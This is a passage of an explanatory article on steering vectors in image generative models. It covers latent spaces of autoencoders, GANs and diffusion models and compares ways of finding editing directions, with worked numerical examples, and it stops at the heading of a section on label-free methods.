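# Steering vectors for explaining and changing attributes in image generative models

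## Latent representations of images and the models that use them

An image generative model is a neural network that produces pictures. Most of these models represent a picture internally as a list of numbers, called the latent representation, which the last part of the network turns into pixels. A steering vector is a list of the same length. Adding it to the latent representation changes one property of the picture, such as whether a face smiles or a fruit looks fresh, and ideally leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers use steering vectors to edit images, and some also use them to study how a model produces the property.

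### From pixels to a short list and back

A grayscale picture 160 pixels wide and 90 pixels high is a list of 14,400 brightness values, one for each pixel. This list is awkward to work with because no single value shows whether the picture is of a ripe watermelon or a rotten one. It is also longer than it needs to be, because neighbouring pixels in a real photograph tend to be similar, and nearly all arbitrary combinations of 14,400 values look like static.

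An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder f turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent representation z = f(x), and the decoder g turns z back into an image g(z). *Contrastive Steering Vectors for Autoencoder Explainability* (González Mora, Ponce and Martínez-Villaseñor, 2025) describes one built for watermelon pictures, which reduces each picture's 14,400 values to 1,000. Each position in the shorter list is a latent dimension. Training compares the reconstruction g(f(x)) with the original x and gradually adjusts both networks to shrink the difference. Nobody specifies what any of the 1,000 numbers should represent. Because they cannot hold 14,400 independent values, the encoder has to keep the information that matters most for rebuilding the picture.

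Much depends on how one measures the difference. Comparing pixel by pixel gives odd results: shift a striped melon sideways by one pixel and the error is large, though a person sees the same melon. A perceptual loss avoids this by passing both images through a vision network that someone has already trained, and comparing the network's internal activations (its "features") instead of the pixels. González Mora and colleagues used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network. If φⱼ(x) stands for the activations of layer j when the network receives image x, the perceptual loss between two images x and x′ is

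Σⱼ ‖φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)‖²

that is, the squared distance between the two sets of activations, summed over a chosen set of layers. The final watermelon autoencoder used this loss plus an ordinary pixel error, because the combination reproduced the gray shading and the detail better to the researchers' eyes.

A latent representation can be thought of as a point in space. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) gives the example of an autoencoder whose latent representation has only three numbers, so that every image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Points that lie close together usually decode to similar pictures. If the colour images lay on one side of this space and the black-and-white images on the other, moving the point for a black-and-white picture towards the colour side would give almost the same picture in colour. The same arithmetic applies to a representation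 with 1,000 numbers, although nobody can visualise that space.

### Four families of model

The plain autoencoder is the simplest case. Its training doesn't constrain where latent representations fall in the space, so there may be large gaps between them, and a point picked at random to generate an image may decode to a blurry one.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), addresses the gaps in the latent space. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension instead of a single value. The latent representation is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a normal distribution. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the distribution of these draws departs from a fixed "prior" distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and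 standard deviation 1 in each dimension. After training, decoding a random draw from the prior should produce a plausible image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a decoder, called the generator, but no encoder. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training teaches the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for training data. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

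Much of the work on steering images uses one GAN, StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, developed at Nvidia. On the way to a picture it computes several lists in turn, and each has its own latent space:

- Z holds the starting list, 512 numbers drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
- W holds the 512 numbers that a small eight-layer network computes from the starting list.
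- S, or style space, holds the numbers that each layer of the generator computes from the list in W and uses to scale its own feature maps, the grids of activations from which the image takes shape.

Each dimension of S is called a channel. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) reports 9,088 channels in a version of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, that produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Some editing methods also use a space called W+, which has a separate list of 512 numbers for each of the generator's 18 layers.

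A GAN has no encoder, so it provides latent representations for the images it generates but not for real photographs. To edit a real photograph, a researcher must first search for a latent representation that reproduces it or train a separate encoder to produce one. Wu and colleagues found that combining the two worked best.

Diffusion models, the family behind Stable Diffusion, work in many steps. Training adds more and more random noise to real images and fits a network to predict the noise. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In a GAN one list fixes the whole image, whereas a diffusion model, as *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out, has a new set of internal activations at every timestep. Schaerf goes through the places in such a model that people have called latent:

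- The starting noise mainly affects composition, and small changes to it can suddenly give a completely different picture.
- The encoded text prompt has a strong influence, but halfway between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse the model produced the interior of a room.
- In a latent diffusion model, the denoising takes place on a compressed image, for example a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which the decoder of a VAE expands into pixels at the end.
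- The denoising network has activations of its own. Many models use a U-Net, a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, and the activations at that bottleneck, across all timesteps, form what *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats as the semantic latent space.

The compressed image is the closest equivalent to an autoencoder's latent representation, and it determines the final picture because the decoder receives nothing else. But Schaerf compares it to a JPEG file, because it stores each picture compactly without arranging pictures by what they show. A direction that corresponds to "older" or "smiling" is therefore less likely to appear there than in W. According to *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), modern generators rely on an autoencoder to compress images, including autoregressive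 models, which predict an image's discrete codes one at a time before a decoder turns them into pixels.

### Attributes, and why a latent dimension rarely has a name

An attribute is a property of an image that a person can name, such as age, a smile, eyeglasses or freshness. Formally, it can be a function A that assigns 1 to images with the property and 0 to images without it. People, not the model, define this function and decide which images have the property. For example, the watermelon dataset had three labels, "good", "mild" and "rotten", and González Mora and colleagues grouped the mild melons with the good ones to get a yes-or-no attribute.

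A trained model usually does not reserve one latent dimension for each attribute, such as dimension 12 for age and dimension 13 for hair length. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates a simple mathematical reason for this with faces. In its example, an ideal latent representation consists of three numbers: the angle of the face a, the brightness of the skin s and the length of the hair h. Rotating the space gives three new numbers, each a different blend of all three properties. The first is 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h. The angle a enters the second with a weight of 0.25 and the third with a weight of −0.61.

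The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers a, s and h. But none of the new numbers corresponds to a single attribute. Raising only the first one turns the head, brightens the skin and lengthens the hair.

Rotating an autoencoder's latent space does not change the reconstruction error if the decoder reverses the rotation. Let U be the rotation and Uᵀ its reverse. If the encoder f(x) becomes U f(x) and the decoder g(z) becomes g(Uᵀz), the reconstruction is g(UᵀU f(x)) = g(f(x)), the same image as before. An autoencoder with nameable dimensions therefore has the same reconstruction error as infinitely many versions with scrambled dimensions.

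*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved more generally that, without labels and without built-in assumptions about the model and the data, no method can be sure of recovering the separate factors behind a set of images, however many images it has. This is because for any set of factors there is another set, thoroughly mixed from it, that produces the same images with the same probabilities. A particular design might still favour nameable dimensions in practice, so the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets to find out. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they report that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Settings and the random seed mattered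 more, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels.

Still, some designs align single dimensions with visible attributes better than chance. A VAE adds noise to each latent dimension independently, which breaks the symmetry between rotations of the latent space. Rolínek and colleagues show that this pushes the decoder towards dimensions with separate effects on the image. StyleGAN's style space, S, is another partial exception. Wu and colleagues found many channels in S that each appear to control a single visible feature, such as the presence of an earring, while single dimensions of W usually affect several attributes. They attribute the difference to the architecture, in which a number in W or W+ feeds the style parameters of at least one entire layer, while a channel in S feeds only one feature map.

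A steering vector can change all the dimensions at once, so steering is possible even when the individual dimensions are nameless. In the rotated face example, the vector (0.75, 0.25, −0.61) turns the head and does nothing else. Entanglement is a more serious problem. Two attributes are entangled when changing one through the latent space also changes the other, often because of the training images. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) describes a face model in which being a man was entangled with having a mustache because the two went together in the dataset, and warns of the same problem with heavy makeup and lipstick. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found age entangled with eyeglasses in StyleGAN.

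Karras and colleagues explain how combinations of attributes missing from the training data can bend a latent space. If the training set has no long-haired men, the generator should never produce one. But inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution that fills Z, so every region of Z must decode to some image. The map from Z to images therefore has to curve to leave out the missing combination, and a straight step towards longer hair may also make the face more feminine. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the network that computes it can undo much of the curvature, which is the usual reason for steering in W rather than Z.

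### What it means to explain a generator

Most methods for explaining image models address classifiers. A classifier assigns a label to a picture, and these methods usually try to identify which parts of the picture led to that label. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, typically alter parts of the input, record how the output changes and give each part a score. People can understand these scores because each one refers to a visible part of the picture, such as the ears.

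An image generator turns a latent representation, a list of unlabeled numbers, into an image. A high score for number 239 means little until someone shows how that number affects the image. Explaining a generator therefore means identifying which changes to the latent representation make an attribute appear or disappear and, more ambitiously, how the decoder produces those changes in the image. González Mora and colleagues frame the task as asking what happens when a parameter is adjusted and whether anything can be done to get a different outcome. They also make the more ambitious claim that steering vectors explain how a model constructs an attribute. Answering their two questions does not establish this, because a person can know how changing the latent representation affects the image without knowing how the decoder produces the effect.

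Finding an attribute in the latent representation z does not show that the decoder uses it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports an example from models that encode and reconstruct fluid flows. One direction in the latent space predicted the shape of the flow's spectrum with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving z along that direction barely changed the flow that the decoder drew. An untrained encoder gave a correlation of 0.96, so the correlation came mostly from the input and hardly from what the model had learned. Fluid flows are not photographs, but the example is enough to show that testing whether a decoder uses an attribute requires changing z and looking at the result.

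The expression for such a change is g(z + αv), where z is the latent representation of the starting image, v is the steering vector and the strength, α, sets how far to move. At α = 0 the result is g(z), the model's own reconstruction. An edit should be compared with this reconstruction, because the original photograph also differs from the edit by whatever the encoder lost. A negative α moves the other way, say from old towards young. The same notation works for every family of models. z can be the watermelon autoencoder's 1,000 numbers, a list from W or the activations at a U-Net's bottleneck, with g as the rest of the network. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface built on this operation, in which a user picks a starting cat, a pair of contrasting examples and a step size, and watches the cat turn orange. The paper treats the straight-line step as a fast approximation,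 which may work around one starting image and fail around another.

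## What a steering vector is and how it is applied

Steering replaces the image g(z) with g(z + αv). An example small enough to work out by hand shows how the new image depends on the vector v and the strength α.

### The arithmetic on a three-pixel melon

Suppose that a latent representation has three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and that a picture has three pixels: the left half of a melon, the right half and the background. An invented decoder computes the brightness of each pixel:

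- left half = 20z₁ + 10z₂
- right half = 20z₁ + 10z₃
- background = 10z₂ + 10z₃

The starting melon is z = (4, 3, 5). The steering vector v = (−1, 1, −1) should make the melon look rotten by darkening it, mainly on the right.

| Strength α | z + αv | Left half | Right half | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (5, 2, 6) | 120 | 160 | 80 |
| 0 | (4, 3, 5) | 110 | 130 | 80 |
| 1 | (3, 4, 4) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
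| 2 | (2, 5, 3) | 90 | 70 | 80 |

A strength of 1 darkens the left half by 10 and the right half by 30. Doubling the strength doubles both changes, and a negative strength brightens the melon. The background depends on z₂ and z₃, but it stays at 80 because one rises by as much as the other falls.

This decoder is linear, so v has the same effect on every melon. A different melon at (5, 1, 4) has pixel values of 110, 140 and 50. Adding v gives 100, 110 and 50, again a drop of 10 on the left and 30 on the right.

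Real decoders are not linear. For a small step,

g(z + αv) ≈ g(z) + αJ(z)v

where J(z) is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent dimension at the point z. Since this table differs from one point to another, the same vector can darken one melon a lot and another hardly at all.

The strength α has no natural unit, because doubling v and halving α gives the same image. The same strength may therefore be a much bigger step in one study than in another. Li and colleagues measure strength relative to the difference between two contrasting examples, so α = 1 moves the starting image by the whole difference.

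### Similar operations

Several other techniques also change a latent representation or an image, but they do different jobs.

- Interpolation moves from one image to another along (1 − t)z_A + tz_B. At t = 1 the second image has replaced the first, with all its attributes. Steering takes a difference such as z_B − z_A and adds it to other images. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, writes this as an analogy: if A is to B as C is to an unknown image, the unknown is C + B − A.
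- Latent optimisation searches for a new latent representation for one particular image. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, did this with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their search improves the match while penalising large moves and changes to the person's identity. It takes 98 seconds, and the next photograph needs a new search.
- An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, ideally without a person noticing. Steering is supposed to produce a change that people can see.
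- Random noise moves z in no particular direction. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given steering vector, so very little of it goes towards the attribute.
- Training with attribute labels changes the model itself. In Fader Networks, a design from 2017, the decoder receives the attribute as a separate input that a user can turn up or down. González Mora and colleagues contrast this with steering, which works on a model that someone has already trained without labels.

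### From smile vectors to steering vectors

The idea came from research on language. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that they could take the vector for the word "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman" and get a vector close to the one for "queen". *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) applied the same arithmetic to the latent representations of faces generated by a GAN. Using one example image per concept gave unstable results, but averaging the representations of three examples gave consistent ones.

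The method worked only on faces that the GAN had generated. A month later, *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* combined a GAN with a VAE, whose encoder allowed researchers to edit photographs. The paper introduced "visual attribute vectors" for features such as eyeglasses and bangs. When the researchers added bangs to a face, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the existing hair.

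White used the shorter name "smile vector" and applied the vector in both directions, to add or remove smiles. He also set up an online service that did this automatically.

The language of steering was first used in 2019, in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019), which studied how far a step in latent space could zoom, shift, rotate or recolour an image. The paper took the word "steerable" from steerable filters, an image-processing technique from 1991. The next year, *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) described multiplying a "steering vector" by a strength α, which is how the term is used now.

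The term at first had a narrower meaning in research on language models. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for a vector that, when added to GPT-2's internal activations, would make the model produce one chosen sentence exactly. They then used differences between such vectors to change the sentiment of restaurant reviews. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the opposite direction, from positive to negative, a strength of 1.5 turned one review into a garbled repetition of the word "bitter".

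In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) credits the 2022 paper with coining "steering vector", but the GAN paper had used the term 17 months earlier. Later work on language models mostly dropped the search for exact sentences. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes a vector directly from as few as two prompts. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use the form h + αw, where h is a list of the model's activations and w is a vector that they rescale to length 1. This is the same operation as z + αv. The term has since returned to work on images, where González Mora and colleagues take their definition from a paper on language models.

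### One vector for every image

Researchers usually compute one steering vector, called a global direction, and add it to every image. Alternatively, a network or a search can compute an image-specific direction, v(z), for each starting image. A global direction is simpler and easier to study, but using one assumes that "older" or "more rotten" is the same direction everywhere in the latent space.

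Jahanian and colleagues found that one vector can have uneven effects across different kinds of images. They used the same vector for all 1,000 categories of pictures that BigGAN generates. A vector for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another turned red sports cars blue but did not turn fire engines blue.

This unevenness may come from the training images, since sports cars come in many colours and nearly all fire engines are red. Across 100 categories, those with more varied training images tended to allow larger changes. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness but only 0.28 for horizontal shifts, so variety in the data explains at most part of the unevenness. In language models, too, a vector can work on some inputs and fail or have the reverse effect on others, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

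Jahanian and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a single direction. Suppose a network F chooses the direction for each z, and the result is g(z + αF(z)). Two zooms of size α should give the same result as one zoom of size 2α. If the latent representations have to match too, then

z + 2αF(z) = z₁ + αF(z₁), where z₁ = z + αF(z)

which simplifies to F(z) = F(z₁). They conclude that F does not depend on z at all. But the equation only shows that the direction stays the same along each path. It allows different images to have different paths. For instance, in a space with three numbers (a, b, c), the direction could be (cos c, sin c, 0). Moving that way never changes c, so each path is straight, yet images with different values of c move in different directions.

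Patashnik and colleagues measured how much the directions differ from face to face. For each text prompt, such as "purple hair", they trained a network called a mapper, which takes a face's latent representation w and returns a step M(w). The edited image is g(w + M(w)). They ran a test set of celebrity photographs through the mappers and compared every pair of steps for the same prompt using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

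Across eight prompts, the mean similarity ranged from 0.73 for purple hair to 0.84 for curly hair and for an afro. The mappers work in W+, where a latent representation has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero. The steps for different faces therefore share a large part, which a global direction could capture.

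The steps are still far from identical, since a cosine similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees. If one face's step has length 1, its component along the other face's step is 0.73 and its perpendicular component is 0.68. The perpendicular component could fit the hairstyle to a particular head, or it could make no visible difference. Cosine similarity can't distinguish the two because it compares latent representations, not pictures.

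The method may also cause some of the similarity, because one network produces all the steps for a prompt and its training penalises long steps. The comparison leaves out steps for different prompts. If the steps for "curly hair" and "surprised" were also similar, some of the similarity would be unrelated to the attribute.

Patashnik and colleagues also built global directions and compared their results with the mappers'. For the prompt "Trump", the global direction gave faces blond hair and squinting eyes but missed the likeness, which the mapper captured better. For "Mohawk hairstyle", both worked. For "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and left the rest of the face mostly unchanged, while the mapper failed. They conclude that a global direction is enough for simple, common attributes, and that a mapper is better for specific people.

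The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using global rather than image-specific steps, because the global directions are in style space, S, and the mappers are in W+. The researchers attribute the mapper's failure with wrinkles to W+. The similarities also don't predict which prompts need a mapper. The steps for "Beyonce" had a mean similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for purple hair, even though the researchers recommend a mapper for edits that create a particular person's likeness.

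### Where a straight line fails

Increasing α moves z along a straight line, which in many latent spaces soon leaves the region the model was trained on.

White gives an example with 100 latent dimensions, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of such a vector is the sum of 100 terms that average 1, so nearly all the vectors have a length close to √100 = 10 and lie in a thin shell around the origin. The midpoint between two of them has a length of only about 7, which puts it inside the shell, in a region where the model has had almost no training. Steering usually makes vectors too long instead. For example, adding a perpendicular step of length 10 to a vector of length 10 gives a length of about 14, which is well outside the shell.

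White's remedy for interpolation is to follow an arc that stays in the shell. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues do the same for steering:

z(θ) = ‖z₀‖(u cos θ + v sin θ)

Here ‖z₀‖ is the length of the starting vector, v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and u is the part of z₀ perpendicular to v, also scaled to length 1. Increasing the angle θ moves z along a circle without changing z's length. The path naturally ends at 90 degrees, where z points in the same direction as v.

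At that point nothing remains of u, which distinguished one starting image from another. The method still gives different images in BigGAN because the researchers change only the part of the latent representation that enters the first layer and keep the rest. On long zooms, straight paths ended in distorted pictures, while the circular ones ended in plausible close-ups. The shell argument applies to spaces with a fixed distribution, such as Z, but not directly to W.

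A second difficulty is that a decoder stretches its latent space unevenly. A small step δ from z changes the image by roughly ‖J(z)δ‖, which depends on z in a real model but not in the three-pixel example. If we measure distance by how much the image changes, the shortest path between two points is usually a curve, called a geodesic. *Words in Motion* describes vector arithmetic as approximating movement in such a curved space.

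The curvature matters more for some edits than for others. Jahanian and colleagues trained a network to take many small steps and choose a new direction at each one, so that its path could bend. The results were broadly similar to those of a straight line, which fell short of the target zoom but kept the pictures more realistic. For simple changes such as zooming, a straight line seems adequate over a moderate distance.

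Beyond that distance, increasing α often has less and less effect. When Jahanian and colleagues zoomed in on a Persian cat, it stopped growing at a certain size, and when they zoomed out, the picture became unrealistic. They could not rotate a pizza at any value of α. A curved path would not necessarily help, since the generator may be unable to produce the target image. Training a GAN for handwritten digits on shifted, zoomed and rotated copies of its training images extended the range, but the same approach failed on a more varied set of small photographs.

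In an autoencoder, steering can also produce a latent representation that the encoder could never output. Many networks use a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the encoder's last layer has one, no encoded image has a negative number in z, but steering can introduce one. In the three-pixel example, a strength of 5 gives z = (−1, 8, 0) and an impossible brightness of −20 for the right half of the melon.

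This could affect the watermelon experiment. González Mora and colleagues state that their autoencoder uses only ReLU activations, and their steering vectors have negative components, which they sometimes double. If the layer that outputs z has a ReLU, some of their edits may give the decoder values it never received in training. Even a convincingly rotten melon would then be evidence of how the decoder extrapolates, and only indirect evidence of how it draws the rotten melons in the dataset.

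One way to look for this problem is to encode the edited image again and compare f(g(z + αv)) with z + αv. A large gap suggests that the edit has left the region the encoder uses, but some gap is normal. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* shows that repeated encoding and decoding moves latent representations even without steering, and that ordinary training creates points that they drift towards. The gap for an edited image therefore needs to be compared with the gap for the same image at α = 0.

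## Ways of finding a steering vector

The arithmetic of steering is the same for any vector. Researchers find the vector by averaging labelled examples, fitting a linear classifier, running gradient descent through the decoder, or taking directions from the model itself without labels. These methods can give quite different directions for the same attribute.

### The difference of means

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

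v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average latent representation for images with the attribute, and μ₋ is the average for images without it. The method needs a latent representation and a yes-or-no label for each image. It requires no training and has no settings to tune.

Each component of v is the difference between the two groups' means in one latent dimension. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) shows that this is equivalent to predicting each dimension from the label with a separate linear regression. The vector therefore estimates how the latent representation changes, on average, when the label changes.

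The vector v includes every difference between the groups, wanted or not. If a photographer took the pictures of rotten melons in dimmer light, adding v would darken the whole picture as well as make the melon look rotten. Contrastive pairs reduce this problem. If both pictures in a pair show the same melon under the same lamp, before and after it rots, the shape and lighting cancel in the subtraction. The formula stays the same, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

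The averages also need enough examples. In a latent space with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, two groups of 100 images drawn from the same distribution would give a vector about √(1,000 × 2/100) ≈ 4.5 long by chance. With 10,000 images in each group, the length falls to about 0.45. This probably partly explains why Radford and colleagues got unstable results from single examples.

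### The normal of a separating plane

A linear classifier gives each latent representation a score, wᵀz + b, which is a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. Images with a positive score go into one group and the rest into the other. The points with a score of exactly zero form a plane, or its equivalent in more than three dimensions. The steering vector is the plane's normal, the direction perpendicular to it:

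v = w / ‖w‖

A step in this direction raises the classifier's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

The best-known method of this kind is InterFaceGAN, which first appeared in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a fuller account in *InterFaceGAN*. They assume that every yes-or-no attribute has a separating plane in the latent space, and that the attribute's score grows in proportion to the distance from that plane. A step of α along the plane's normal should then raise the score by λα, where λ is a constant.

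To find the planes, they trained an image-recognition network on labelled celebrity photographs to score faces for attributes such as age and smile. They then generated 500,000 faces and scored them with this network. For each attribute, they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scores were unreliable for ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the plane with the widest margin between two groups, to 70% of these faces and tested it on the rest.

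With PGGAN, an older face generator, the planes correctly classified more than 95% of the clear test cases and more than 75% of the 480,000 faces left out of the selection. The lower figure better reflects accuracy on faces in general, but it would mean little for a rare attribute such as eyeglasses, where always answering "no" can also be right most of the time. In StyleGAN, planes in W separated the faces better than planes in Z.

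Accuracy only shows that a classifier can predict the attribute from z, so Shen and colleagues also edited faces. Moving along the pose normal turned heads smoothly, although the SVM was trained only on the labels "left" and "right". In StyleGAN, applying the edit to all 18 layers raised the pose score by 0.51, and applying it to just the first two raised it by 0.42. Smiles depended mostly on the third to sixth layers. The researchers also labelled 4,000 flawed images and used them to find a direction that repaired visible errors in faces.

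Moving far along the vector eventually produced a different person. Some edits also changed other attributes. For example, making a PGGAN face older could also make it more male, and the researchers countered this by projecting the second attribute out of the vector. They scored the edits with the same network that had supplied the labels, so the published pictures are an important check on the scores.

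### Reading an attribute and changing it

The difference of means and the classifier normal can point in different directions even with perfect labels and unlimited data. The following example uses numbers from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which used them to explain a common mistake in analyzing brain recordings.

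Suppose a model represents each melon with two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂. Fresh melons centre on (−1.5, 0) and rotten ones on (1.5, 0). Within each group, z₁ has variance 1.02, z₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, so melons with a higher z₁ tend to have a lower z₂. Differences in lighting might cause this by pushing the two numbers in opposite directions.

The difference of means is (3, 0). The z₂ component is 0 because fresh and rotten melons have the same average z₂.

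The best linear classifier for these two groups has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a group. This gives a vector in the direction of (1, 2), about 63 degrees away from the difference of means. The classifier puts twice as much weight on z₂ as on z₁, although z₂ on its own contains no information about rot.

It does so because z₂ helps remove the effect of lighting from z₁. Within each group, a melon whose z₂ is 1 below average has a z₁ that is about 2 above average. Adding 2z₂ to z₁ cancels this part of the variation. The average gap between fresh and rotten melons remains 3, but the variance within each group drops from 1.02 to 0.42. The share of melons on the wrong side of the boundary falls from about 7% to 1%.

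So (1, 2) is the better direction for recognising a rotten melon, but a poor one for making a melon rotten. The average fresh melon is at (−1.5, 0). Adding the difference of means moves it to (1.5, 0), the average rotten melon, where the classifier's score z₁ + 2z₂ is 1.5. A step of (0.6, 1.2) along the classifier normal reaches the same score, but moves the melon to (−0.9, 1.2). Its z₁ is then only a fifth of the way from the fresh average to the rotten one, and its z₂ is more than three standard deviations from the average of either group, so hardly any real melons are nearby. If the decoder uses z₁ to draw the rot, the picture will show a mostly fresh melon, perhaps in strange lighting.

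Haufe and colleagues distinguish in general between a "filter", the classifier weights that show how to read a variable from the data, and a "pattern", which describes how the data change when the variable changes. In their field, a surgeon who confused the two and used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

They also prove that a linear filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern a is

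a ∝ Σ_z w

where Σ_z is the covariance of all the data, with both groups together. In the melon example the total variance of z₁ is 3.27, because it includes the gap between the groups, and the other entries stay the same. Multiplying by (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0), the direction of the difference of means.

If all latent dimensions have the same variance and no correlations, multiplying by Σ_z in this formula changes only the length of w. A GAN's starting space Z usually has this property, so the SVM normal and the difference of means should nearly coincide there if the boundary is flat, as InterFaceGAN assumes. They can differ in W or in an autoencoder's latent space, where nothing keeps the dimensions uncorrelated.

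Pahde and colleagues tested the distinction on image classifiers. They added known features to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. Comparing a network's activations with and without the feature gave them a true direction for each image. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to this direction, while the SVM separated the images better. Measuring closeness to the true direction somewhat favours the difference of means, which is also a difference between activations, but it is the appropriate measure for steering, which has to reproduce the change in activations that the feature causes.

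The difference of means still doesn't measure cause and effect, so in the dataset with dimly lit rotten melons, it would include the dimness. A classifier could learn to discount the dimness if the lighting also varied within each group. The better vector for editing therefore depends on the attribute and the data.

*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of direction on a modern system, whose encoder turns a photograph of a person into a set of vectors called tokens. A text-to-image model can use these tokens to draw the same person in new scenes. The researchers computed both kinds of direction from 202,599 labelled celebrity photographs. After adding a vector to edit a face, they rescaled the result so that the face stayed as far from the average face as before.

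The SVM directions worked better for subtle changes such as rosy cheeks, and the differences of means worked better for large ones such as baldness or a beard. Garibi and colleagues suggest that the SVM may rely on a few highly discriminative dimensions instead of all those relevant to the attribute, which would be enough for classification but not for edits that change a large part of the face. They think the difference of means captures a broader direction but is too imprecise for subtle attributes.

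This partly fits the melon example, where moving a melon further along (1, 2) takes it further from any real melon, so large edits should work worst. But the mechanism is different, because the SVM's problem in the example is that it uses a dimension unrelated to the attribute, not that it uses too few dimensions. Garibi and colleagues did not test their explanation, which could be done by multiplying the SVM normal by the covariance matrix and checking whether the large edits improve.

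The finding is also tentative, because the researchers judged the edits by eye and gave no measurements for this comparison. The accompanying pictures show baldness, a beard and rosy cheeks, but the caption describes them all as SVM edits, so readers cannot compare the two methods themselves.

### Gradient descent through the decoder

The difference of means and the classifier normal depend on where latent representations lie, and neither calculation involves the decoder. A third method searches for a vector that has the right effect on the decoder's output:

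v = argmin over v of the average of L(g(z + αv), target)

L is a loss that measures how far the steered image is from a target. It can be a pixel error, a perceptual loss or the output of another network. The search adds αv to a latent representation, decodes the result, computes the loss and backpropagates through the decoder to find how each component of v affects the loss. It then changes v slightly to reduce the loss and repeats these steps with other images. The decoder's weights stay fixed throughout.

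Suppose the target for the three-pixel melon is to darken the left half by 10 and the right half by 30 without changing the background, and the search starts at v = (0, 0, 0). If the loss is half the squared pixel error, the first step goes in the direction (−8, −1, −3). With a step size of 0.001, v becomes (−0.8, −0.1, −0.3), which changes the three pixels by −17, −19 and −4 and reduces the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 186. Further steps bring v to (−1, 1, −1), which meets the target exactly. The second component changes sign along the way, so a search that stops early can give a misleading impression of what a dimension does.

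The method needs a target for every image. Jahanian and colleagues made theirs by zooming or shifting the generated picture with ordinary image editing. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues point out that this limits the method to changes that software can already make. For other attributes, the loss can come from a network that scores the image, as in GANalyze, which steers towards more memorable pictures. The watermelon method also uses gradient descent on v through a frozen decoder.

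The search looks for a vector that lowers the loss, so the result is only as good as the loss. If the loss is based on another network's score, the search may find a vector that raises the score without a matching visible change in the image, much like an adversarial perturbation. The search is also slow. In a timing test on BigGAN at 512 by 512 pixels, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues needed 40 minutes to learn one direction with Jahanian and colleagues' method.

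### Directions found without labels

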